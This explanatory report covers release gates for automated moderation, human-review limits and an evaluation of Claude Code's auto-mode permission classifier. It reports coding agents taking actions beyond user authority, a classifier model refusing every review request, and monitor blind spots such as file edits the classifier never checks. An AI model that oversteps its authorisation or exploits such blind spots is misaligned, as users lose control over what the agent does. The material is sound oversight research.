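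The machine missed no violating posts in the weapons category, but the test was so small that this category still has the highest bound on false allows. Meeting even a 2% limit would take 149 violating cases without a miss, and a realistic limit for weapons would be much stricter. The machine could still block the posts it flags, but a person would have to decide the rest. The staff have time to review the category's 50 posts a day, but none of them can tell a dangerous recipe from school chemistry. The platform therefore blocks the whole category until it has more evidence or a qualified reviewer. This raises the false-block rate to 100%, which the category's owner has to accept explicitly.

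The medical advice policy forbids dangerous tips. The machine misses very few of them but wrongly marks 8% of legitimate posts for blocking. It may therefore publish posts on its own, while people check the ones it marks. If 200 of 5,000 medical posts a day violate the policy, the machine marks nearly all of these and 384 legitimate ones, so people review about 584 posts instead of 5,000.

Fraud and medical advice together need about 1,584 reviews a day, which the staff can manage. If the number of fraud posts doubled, the total would be 2,584. The platform would then have to hire reviewers, automate part of a category or put a whole category out of scope. It should not raise a limit just so the machine can handle the surplus.

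Each bound in the table is calculated separately at 95% confidence. Because each of the eight tests can lead to a separate permission, a stricter gate would divide the 5% error allowance among them, as described in the previous section. The bound on false allows would rise to 1.8% for spam and 1.4% for medical advice, but no outcome would change.

### Automate part of a category

A category that fails as a whole may still contain cases that the machine decides well. In selective prediction, a model decides only the cases it is most confident about, and the rest go to a person or another process. Chow's rule is an early example.

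*GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a small decision model, distinguishes two ways of leaving a case undecided. In deferral, the developer sets a confidence threshold after training, and the system refers every case below it. In abstention, the model learns during training to answer "I don't know". The developer can change the deferral threshold at any time, but must train the model further to change when it abstains. A system can use both, and testers should count both as referred cases.

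Testers usually judge such a system by plotting its error rate against its coverage, the share of cases the model decides. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), a study of cancer screening, describes how to draw this curve. Testers rank the test cases by the model's confidence, keep a given share from the top, and calculate the error rate among those. They repeat this for every share from a single case to the whole set. If the model's confidence is informative, the error rate falls as the model decides fewer cases.

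Two models with nearly the same overall accuracy can have different curves. In one test of AI agents, Claude Sonnet 5 was wrong in 27.5% of all cases and GPT-5.4 in 27.2%. In the half of cases where each model was most confident, Sonnet 5 was wrong in 16.3% and GPT-5.4 in 20.8%. Sonnet 5's confidence distinguished its correct answers from its mistakes more reliably, so it could decide more cases without people at the same error rate.

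The area under the curve summarises it in one number, and a smaller area is better. Researchers calculate the area in slightly different ways, so the figures are comparable only within a study. The curve normally combines false allows and false blocks, and its denominator is the cases that the machine decided. A gate instead needs a separate curve for each type of error in each category, with all violating cases as the denominator for false allows and all legitimate cases as the denominator for false blocks.

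Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, points out that a stricter threshold does not always lower the error rate among the cases that pass it. The rate can rise, for example, if a model is most confident about a kind of case it gets wrong.

### How much review a target requires

The figures for Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 come from *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, September 2026), a study by the AI company Scale AI. It tested 16 AI agents on 750 audits of hospital records. For example, an agent might have to determine whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searched the record, applied the clinical standard, and gave a verdict of yes, no, or one of two kinds of "cannot tell", with a percentage for its confidence.

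The study set targets for the share of correct verdicts from the agent and human reviewers together:

combined accuracy = coverage × accuracy of accepted verdicts + (1 − coverage) × accuracy of reviewers

Chatrath and colleagues used no human reviewers and instead assumed that people would correctly resolve 90% of the cases they received. They used half of the cases to look for the threshold that needed the least review while beating the target by five percentage points, then tested it on the other half. An agent qualified only if the 95% lower bound on combined accuracy reached the target, which is the same principle as an upper bound on errors. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of the thresholds qualified with the five-point margin and 46% without it.

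At a target of 76%, for example, Claude Opus 5 sent 22.4% of the cases to review. About 82% of the verdicts it kept were correct, so combined accuracy was 0.776 × 82% + 0.224 × 90%, or about 84%. The lower bound was 80.7%, and Opus 5 qualified.

The table shows the share of cases that went to review at three targets.

| Agent | Target 71% | Target 76% | Target 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.8% | 22.4% | 37.9% |
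| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.0% | 29.6% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.5% (failed) | 39.2% | 59.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.1% (failed) | 10.9% (failed) | 37.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 33.6% | 100% | 100% |

For Opus 5, raising the target by nine points increased the share of cases sent to review from almost none to more than a third. The share rises in jumps because a threshold can only separate cases with different confidence values. If an agent gives 95% confidence on a fifth of its cases, either all of those cases go to review or none do.

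Gemini-3.1-Pro had an extreme form of this problem because it used only five confidence values. At the two higher targets, the only threshold that was good enough on the first half sent every case to review. The agent formally qualified because the study assumed that reviewers alone would be right 90% of the time, but it decided no cases itself. A minimum for coverage would rule out such a pass.

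GLM-5.2 failed at the lower targets for a different reason: its thresholds were too permissive. At the 76% target it needed the least review of all 16 agents, and its observed combined accuracy was 76.2%, but the lower bound was only 72.5%. It passed at 80% because the higher target led to a stricter threshold, so the failures at lower targets don't show that the agent was useless.

These results depend strongly on how accurate reviewers are assumed to be. Averaged over all agents and targets, 53% of cases went to review when reviewers were right 90% of the time. The share rose to 76% when reviewers were right 80% of the time and fell to 39% when they were perfect. The cases that reach people are also harder than average, so accuracy measured on ordinary cases would overstate how well reviewers do. Chatrath and colleagues calculated the minimum reviewer accuracy each agent needed to qualify.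 At the 76% target, it was 69% for Opus 5 and 89% for GPT-5.6-Luna. A gate can require the review team to meet such a minimum.

The study also supports treating categories separately. "Yes" verdicts were right 86% of the time and "medically ambiguous" ones only 34%, but the agents' average confidence differed much less, at 89% and 80%. Sending every "cannot tell" verdict to review, whatever its confidence, led to slightly less review on average (49% compared with 53%), although Chatrath and colleagues had expected it to waste reviewers' time. Confidence still helped to identify errors within each kind of verdict, so the best rule would use both the verdict and its confidence.

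### If no threshold passes

Sometimes no threshold satisfies every limit. Lonkar's November 2026 paper covers software that reads invoices, bank statements and other financial documents. It requires an upper bound within the limit for each critical kind of error, such as a wrong amount, a missing minus sign or a wrong currency. It also limits the share of documents sent for review to what staff can handle. If no threshold meets all these conditions, the system does not qualify for automatic processing, and the developer may not relax the threshold after seeing the test errors.

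The limit on review serves the same purpose as a minimum for coverage. A system that marks too many cases as doubtful fails even if its own decisions are excellent.

A system that fails the gate may still be useful. For example, one that cannot be trusted to release payments might still save clerks typing. Lonkar describes four levels of use. At the first, the developer only measures the system. At the second, people verify every critical field before anyone acts on it. The third allows automation for selected low-risk documents or fields, and the fourth allows it throughout a defined area of use.

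The paper reports no experiment and its documents are invented, so it offers no evidence about how often real systems fail at every threshold. The other studies suggest such failures are common when limits are strict. Messoudi and Mansar's most reliable method usually found no acceptable threshold at a 5% limit. In the hospital study, when reviewers were right only 80% of the time, 311 of 496 combinations of agent and target left every case to people.

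A developer whose system fails the test can improve the system, narrow the category or collect more test cases, and then test again on new cases. Narrowing the category often helps most. For example, a fraud category might contain both stolen card numbers, which the machine recognises easily, and investment scams, which are harder for it to recognise. The platform could define stolen card numbers as a separate category and automate it if the system passed a test on that category.

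### Where the law requires a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The automatic refusal of an online loan application is a standard example. Deleting a spam comment would rarely have a significant enough effect, but closing an account that somebody relies on for income might. An organisation may make decisions covered by the article only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The European Commission proposed rewording the article in November 2025, so organisations should check the text now in force.

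A decision may still count as automated even if a person confirms it. In the SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay their debts. The agency argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. So if an employee confirms each result in a category but nearly always follows the score, Article 22 may still apply, and the category can't safely be treated as under human review.

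Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms, except small ones, must let users complain about decisions to remove content, suspend accounts or leave reported content up. Article 20(6) requires appropriately qualified staff to supervise the decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not rely solely on automated means. A category that passes both tests can therefore still need reviewers. If the platform in the example automatically blocks 15,000 spam posts a day and 1% of the posters complain, it needs up to 150 more reviews a day. Its staff can handle them, but the gate's capacity calculation has to include them.

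The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that score creditworthiness or select job applicants. The entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their results and stop them. For most systems, it does not require a person to approve each decision, so automatic decisions could comply with Article 14 and still be unlawful under the GDPR.

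These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). Mills reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) that the oversight duties for the listed uses remain the same.

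Most of these rules matter more for blocking than for allowing, because the harm to the person concerned usually comes from a refusal. A regulated category can therefore suit the arrangement used for medical advice, in which the machine allows cases and people check the blocks, even if the machine's false-block rate is very low.

### Is human review always the cautious choice?

Sending every doubtful category to people keeps the machine's unproven decisions from taking effect. This is the safest choice if the reviewers are more accurate than the machine on those cases and can keep up with them. If not, review can make the results worse.

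For medical advice, the upper bound on the machine's false-allow rate is 0.9%, below the 2% limit. To correct false blocks, reviewers check the posts that the machine marks for blocking, which include nearly all the violating posts. If reviewers wrongly release more than about 1.1% of the violating posts they check, the upper bound on the combined false-allow rate exceeds 2%. The gate therefore has to test the machine and the reviewers together. The next section explains how to measure reviewers' errors.

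The earlier cost calculation assumed that reviewers are always right. Lonkar gives a rule that allows for their errors. Let *q* be the probability that the machine is right, *r* the probability that the result is still wrong after review, *c* the cost of a review and *L* the loss from an error. Review has the lower expected cost only if

*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*

Suppose again that a review costs $2 and an error, here a wrong payment amount, costs $500. With perfect reviewers, review is worthwhile if the machine is less than 99.6% likely to be right, which matches the earlier threshold of 0.4%. If 5% of reviewed amounts are still wrong, review is worthwhile only below 94.6%, and reviewing an amount that is 97% likely to be right adds more errors than it removes. The rule probably exaggerates this effect because it uses the same *r* for easy and hard cases. Reviewers seldom change an obviously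 correct result, so they should make fewer errors where the machine is very likely to be right.

Human review also fails when posts arrive faster than staff can review them. If 2,584 posts arrive each day and the staff can handle 2,000, the queue grows by 584 a day and holds almost three days' work after ten days. Hiding the waiting posts blocks legitimate users for longer and longer, while showing them is an untested automatic allow. Lonkar recommends holding back financial documents when processing times out or essential evidence is missing. This is sensible for payments, where a delay usually does less harm than a wrong transfer, but less so for urgent messages or news. Each category therefore needs a rule for what happens when the queue is full, which its owner should set before release.

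An unqualified reviewer is also no better than none. Chatrath and colleagues cite research by Ben Green, who found that requiring human oversight can give false assurance when people can't do the checking. If the platform gave its weapons posts to staff who know no chemistry, it would have a person responsible for each decision but no reason to expect fewer dangerous posts. Blocking the category is more cautious, even though it turns away every legitimate user.

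## Test the human reviewers too

Sending a case to a person lowers the risk only as far as the person decides it correctly. Let *a* be the share of violating cases that the machine allows by itself, *d* the share that it refers to reviewers, and *e* the share of those referred cases that the reviewers wrongly allow. For the whole process,

final false-allow rate = *a* + *de*

False blocks add up in the same way: those the machine makes, plus the legitimate cases that it refers and reviewers then wrongly block.

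Suppose that a machine allows 2% of violating cases, refers 30% and blocks the remaining 68%.

| Share of referred violations that reviewers miss | Final false-allow rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 86% | 28% |

Testing the machine alone would give a false-allow rate of 2% in every row. If the machine would allow 8% of violating cases when deciding every case itself, human review reduces false allows only if reviewers miss less than (8 − 2)/30 = 20% of the violations they receive.

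The most direct test is to send the sealed violating cases through the machine and the reviewers together and count how many are allowed. Testers can then calculate an upper confidence bound on the final false-allow rate in the usual way. Reviewers must not know which cases are tests, or they will check those cases more carefully than normal.

### When more cases arrive than people can review

The number of cases also affects the reviewers' error rate. The discussion platform in the previous section can review 2,000 posts a day. If it has ten reviewers who each read for 400 minutes, they have two minutes per post. If 2,584 posts arrive and the reviewers try to clear them all, they have 93 seconds per post. A miss rate that testers measured at two minutes per post may then no longer apply.

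If the reviewers keep to two minutes, some posts wait. Suppose that posts appear automatically when nobody has read them within a day. With a capacity of *k* posts and *v* arrivals, the share of referred violations that get through is

1 − (*k*/*v*)(1 − *e*)

For reviewers who miss 10% of what they read, this is 1 − 0.774 × 0.9, or about 30%. The final false-allow rate in the example rises from 5% to 11%, although neither the machine nor the reviewers have become less accurate. Blocking the unread posts instead would wrongly block 23% of the referred legitimate ones, even if reviewers made no mistakes. The formula assumes that posts expire at random, so a platform can do better by reviewing the most dangerous ones first.

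A backlog also outlasts the surge that caused it. If arrivals fall back to 1,584 a day after ten days at 2,584, the staff can review 416 of the waiting posts each day and need two weeks to clear all 5,840.

Queues form even when average capacity is sufficient, because cases arrive unevenly. In a simple queueing model with one reviewer and random arrivals, the average wait is *u*/(1 − *u*) times the average review time, where *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy. At 80% the wait is four review times, and at 95% it is 19. Setting a gate on the assumption that every reviewer will be busy all day will therefore produce long delays.

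### Deference to the machine

Reviewers often see the machine's recommendation, which can lead to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or they had a favourable view of AI. A review screen is therefore likely to increase errors if it lets reviewers agree with one click but requires a written reason to disagree.

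Experience reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
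|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The study used a simulated AI system that was wrong unusually often for a product hospitals would keep using. It shows how people respond to advice they believe comes from a good system, but it doesn't measure how often they would make mistakes in a clinic.

Other studies found less deference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine recruited people online for tasks they knew nothing about and had no stake in, such as predicting whether a stranger would commit another crime. The four that found no bias all used experts doing work that matched their jobs. Three of the nine also did this, and they found much weaker evidence of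 bias.

Published results vary too much for an organisation to take its reviewers' miss rate from them. It can measure how much its reviewers defer to the machine by hiding the recommendation on a random share of cases and comparing error rates with and without it. If reviewers miss more violations when they see the recommendation, they should record their own decision before seeing the machine's. This takes longer than confirming a suggestion, so the organisation has to recalculate its review capacity.

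### Lapses when violations are rare

People also miss a larger share of violations when violations are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the original experiment, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, and the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%.

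*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a consistent explanation across this research. When targets are rare, people can still tell them from harmless objects about as well as before, but they need more evidence to report one. This is like raising the threshold for blocking, so misses go up and false alarms usually go down. People may also stop searching sooner. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same pattern as novices.

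Telling reviewers after each case whether they were right can make the lapses worse, because most of the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on road hazards and on diseased blood cells in which rarity increased misses only when participants received feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, however, people responded to rarity by gradually widening the category to include milder examples. Reviewers of a written policy who did the same would block more legitimate cases. Testers can't assume which way a team will drift, so they need to measure both false allows and false blocks.

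Nearly all of this research is on images, and the findings may not carry over to reading posts or commands. Violations are also usually much more common in the review queue than in the overall traffic. On the discussion platform, about a third of the 584 medical posts the machine marks for blocking violate the policy. Lapses are a greater danger when people review unfiltered cases, such as every action a coding agent proposes.

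### Planted cases and blind second review

Airports test their screeners during ordinary work. A system called Threat Image Projection inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag and notifies the screener immediately afterward that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to take more training.

Planted cases may also improve detection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to find a letter T among shapes resembling an L. Only 10% of the 250 real searches contained a T. When the researchers added 50 searches with feedback, either scattered among the real ones or grouped in one block, the students found more of the real targets. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. Further experiments suggested that the benefit came mainly from making targets seem more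 common, not from the feedback alone.

When students searched for both T and O, detection improved most for whichever letter the researchers planted more often. A team that plants only familiar kinds of fraud may therefore get better at finding those and no better at finding new ones. Planting cases can also increase false blocks. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms.

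Planted cases are useful for a release gate mainly because testers know the right answer. Suppose each reviewer handles 200 posts a day and one in 50 is a planted violation. Each reviewer then sees four planted violations a day, and after 15 working days without a miss has passed the 59 cases needed for an upper bound of 5% on the false-allow rate. Pooling the results of ten reviewers would provide enough cases in less than two days, but could hide a reviewer who approves everything. Planted legitimate look-alikes measure false blocks in the same way. The software has to intercept every planted case so that a wrong decision has no effect, and the cases take up some of the reviewers' time.

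In a blind second review, another person decides the same case without seeing the first decision or the machine's recommendation. Blocking whatever either person would block can catch more violations, but the gain depends on how often both people miss the same ones. It can also block more legitimate cases. Two reviewers who each have a 2% false-block rate would together block up to 4% of them.

Becker and colleagues found that a second reader reduced lapses on rare targets in one experiment but not in another. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen. The methods also measure different things. Planted cases may look artificial, while a second review uses real cases but can't reveal errors that both reviewers make. A team can plant cases continuously and give a sample of real ones to a second reviewer, with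 the policy's owner settling disagreements.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic has published figures on both a classifier and the human review it replaced. The company's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user before running a command or changing a file. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and by August the figure was 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to object when they had something substantial to judge. But many had stopped reviewing commands altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped permission requests.

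*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about coding agents and users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the agent had automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not give the user enough information. Such requests often show the command but not its effect. A short, routine-looking command can run a script the user has never seen, and even an attentive reviewer can't tell from the screen what that script will do.

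Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) dates its research preview to 24 March 2026 and its general availability to 10 July. In the March design, the agent could read files and edit those inside the project folder without further checks. The classifier judged everything else, including commands and connections to outside services. It received the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might have led it to a bad decision. It also didn't receive the results of earlier commands, because these could contain hostile instructions. As a result, it sometimes lacked facts about what an action would affect, such as who owned the job the agent was trying to cancel.

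### Why the second stage misses more

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, which reasons in writing before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on real actions by its own employees' agents, real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and synthetic attempts to send private data outside.

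| | False blocks, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 overreaching actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flagged, and it can release them. Adding it can therefore only lower false blocks and raise misses. The formula for referrals gives its error rate. The first stage missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions and referred the other 93.4%. The two stages together missed 17%, so the second stage wrongly released (17 − 6.6)/93.4, or about 11%, of those it received. It released about 4% of the data leaks. Of roughly 850 ordinary actions that the first stage flagged, it released all but about 40.

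In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Fewer false blocks mean fewer interruptions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for another way to continue. The March version returned control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. An agent would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions at a false-block rate of 0.4%, but after only about 235 at 8.5%. Stopping that often would bring back requests so constant that people had stopped reading them.

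Anthropic wrote that whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what auto mode replaces. It was a substantial improvement for users who had switched off all checks, but arguably a step backward for those who read every request carefully. Anthropic called it "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure. To compare auto mode with typical users, the company needed to know how many dangerous actions those users caught.

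### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic published a test of human reviewers in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request did not run that command, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic then ran the classifier on the same commands.

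The published totals allow a full comparison:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 (89.0%) |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 (11.0%) |
| Total | 143 (13.6%) | 910 (86.4%) | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, just 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone.

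Human review helped least with the commands that the classifier wrongly allowed. The testers stopped only 5% of these, compared with 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of six. The commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people as well.

The testers also got worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Research on rare targets would predict this decline, since each tester saw dozens of ordinary requests and only one dangerous one. Fatigue would also produce it, and differences between testers could too, if those who approved requests fastest were more likely to reach 50.

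### How far to trust the comparison

With 1,053 testers, the 95% interval for the share they caught is about 12% to 16%, so sampling error is a minor problem. The larger doubts are about what Anthropic measured and whom it tested.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to favour it. The testers were paid to work in an artificial environment and had no project of their own to lose. The studies of automation bias suggest that such people check less carefully than experts doing their own work. The dangerous commands were also clearly dangerous, which made them easier to catch for a classifier that reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If many testers saw the same few, the 937 correct blocks are much weaker evidence about new commands than blocks of 937 different commands would be.

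A more basic problem is that the published results give no false-block rate for either the testers or the classifier on the ordinary requests in the study. A tester who rejected a random 13.6% of all requests, without reading any of them, would also stop 13.6% of the dangerous ones. The results therefore show that the testers missed most of the dangerous commands, but not how well the testers could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones.

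Some evidence suggests that real developers are inattentive too. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 201 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The 65 who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported doing this more often than the others for six of seven types of action. These habits are self-reported and don't provide a miss rate, but they make it unlikely that the poor result occurred only because the hired testers had nothing at stake.

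Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% included an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as harmful as deleting records from a live database. The figure for flagged sessions in auto mode was 2.4%. Auto mode also had the lower rate at every other level of severity.

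These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose 24 of every 10,000 sessions in each mode were harmful, and the systems flagged all of them. If the systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto-mode sessions in total, the percentages would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Users also chose their own mode, and those working on live systems, where there are more opportunities for serious harm, may have preferred manual approval. A fair comparison would assign the mode at random and count harm in all sessions, or in a random sample from each mode.

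### Tests on ambiguous requests

An independent test gave a much worse result than Anthropic's 17%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 requests for routine work on computer systems, such as deleting old code branches or cancelling jobs. Each request had a clear aim but deliberately vague limits or risks. The agent proposed 253 actions that would change something, and auto mode allowed 81.0% of those that went beyond the user's authority (95% interval, 73.8% to 87.4%).

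Part of the problem was that the classifier never checked 36.8% of the actions, because they were edits to files inside the project. An agent could sometimes edit a file to do something the classifier might have blocked as a command. Of the 160 actions it did check, the classifier allowed 70.3% of the overreaching ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones, so it was about as likely to block a permitted action as an overreaching one.

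Ji and colleagues don't regard their result as contradicting Anthropic's, because they tested a different kind of case. In a later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined what made those cases difficult. They ran the same 128 tasks in November with a newer version of Claude Code and two competing products, and labelled each action by checking whether its targets were on the task's list of permitted targets.

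| Product | Overreaching actions allowed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Each product judged its own agent's actions, so the rows aren't a fair ranking. The Claude Code figures also rest on few cases, and three runs on the same 24 actions produced 13, 10 and 16 misses.

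Of the 143 overreaching actions across the products, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the results of earlier commands. For example, a request to delete old files did not say to delete only the user's own files. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules, Claude Code's misses on the recorded actions fell from 67% to 8% and its false blocks from 42% to 2%. The rules came from the test's answer key, so they were more complete than most users' instructions would be. Even so, the improvement was far larger than adjusting a threshold could produce, because both errors fell at once.

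Using a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the classifier did not solve the problem. Misses fell from ten of the 24 to one, but the model refused all 197 requests to carry out the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On another set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

The comparison with people is also incomplete, because neither Ji's nor Yang's study measured how well users do on the ambiguous cases. Users often know which files belong to whom, so a user who reads the request might catch overreach that a classifier cannot recognise. Anthropic's 1,053 testers did not know this, because the projects were not theirs. The evidence supports using a classifier for visibly dangerous commands, but it does not show whether users or classifiers are better at enforcing limits that the user never wrote down.

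### What Anthropic decided

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026 (Hall, 2026, in *PSA*). Its stated test was whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through requests. This is a relative criterion, like the one Meta uses for its moderation models. Anthropic did not give a maximum miss rate for auto mode in its announcement.

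Anthropic lets the classifier decide on routine commands, but not on every kind of action. The classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Users who want to do these things have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves, and organisations can add their own prohibitions. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, meaning the systems that customers depend on.

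Some customers divide decisions in a similar way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a company article on satisfied users, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each action by hand when working on production infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. About 10% of Gusto's sessions included a block, but the article doesn't report how many of those blocks were correct.

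According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, by late November 2026 auto mode was the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, in version 2.1.283 or later. Organisations with special settings for US health-privacy law still start in manual mode, and administrators at other organisations can turn auto mode off. By default, no mode automatically approves certain actions, such as deleting the user's entire home folder. The guide warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

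Interactive sessions still return control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. This sends the most suspicious sequences of actions to the kind of reviewer who did poorly in Anthropic's study. Users may pay more attention to a rare request that follows several blocks, but the August study tested only ordinary sessions with frequent requests. The miss rate on these referred actions needs its own test, with commands planted after a series of blocks.

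## Audit decisions after release

A category passes the gate on one set of test cases, under one version of the policy and the model. After release, the cases, the policy and the model all change. New kinds of case appear, the product gains users in another country, and the policy's owner rewrites a rule. Attackers vary their wording until something gets through. Legitimate users who are tired of being blocked may leave, which lowers the measured false-block rate without improving the system.

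The model can also change without the organisation doing anything. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, warn that companies that host AI models often update them without changing the version name. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes repeated tests of OpenAI and DeepSeek services on 3,121 texts about social issues. In summer 2025 the tests confirmed announced changes in moderation and revealed unannounced ones.

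Testers therefore need to repeat the tests on a schedule and after every known change. Chishti and Oyinloye propose separate tests for each category of risk, with a gate that blocks any update that fails. When they tried this on several model versions, they found deterioration that did not show up in the overall scores. A fixed set of cases is enough to detect a change, but testers need a fresh sealed set to approve the new version.

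### Silent running and limited release

A new system can first run in shadow mode, in which the old process still makes every decision while software records what the new system would have done. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a trial in Britain's National Health Service in which clinicians could not see the software's output. The team reviewed the output afterwards and used it to choose settings and prepare the safety documents.

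Silent running can reveal false blocks that no test set contained. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a monitor for an AI agent looked for repeated text as a sign of invented content. On its first day, it flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources repeated for good reason, an error that would have recurred daily. The developers fixed it that day, and the monitor raised no alarms in the 26-day trial that followed. This is good evidence about false alarms but little evidence about misses. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested software updates for AI agents with physical bodies. Silent running found 40% of the detected problems after isolated tests had missed them.

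New rules can go through the same stage. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway for a company's AI traffic that applies new controls to real requests without blocking anything. An auditor needs to know which version of the policy is in force, and the gateway shows administrators this alongside the version they have saved.

To get error rates from silent running, people have to label the cases where the old and new processes disagree, plus a random sample of those where they agree, since both processes may make the same mistake. Even then, the trial can't show how attackers will adapt, because a silent filter gives them nothing to react to. A review led by Adelaide University, *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), found that hospitals run silent trials in very different ways and have no clear guidelines for them.

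The next stage is a limited release. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending 5–10% of traffic to the new version, watching it for 24 to 48 hours, and rolling back if results get worse. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends setting the stopping criteria in advance.

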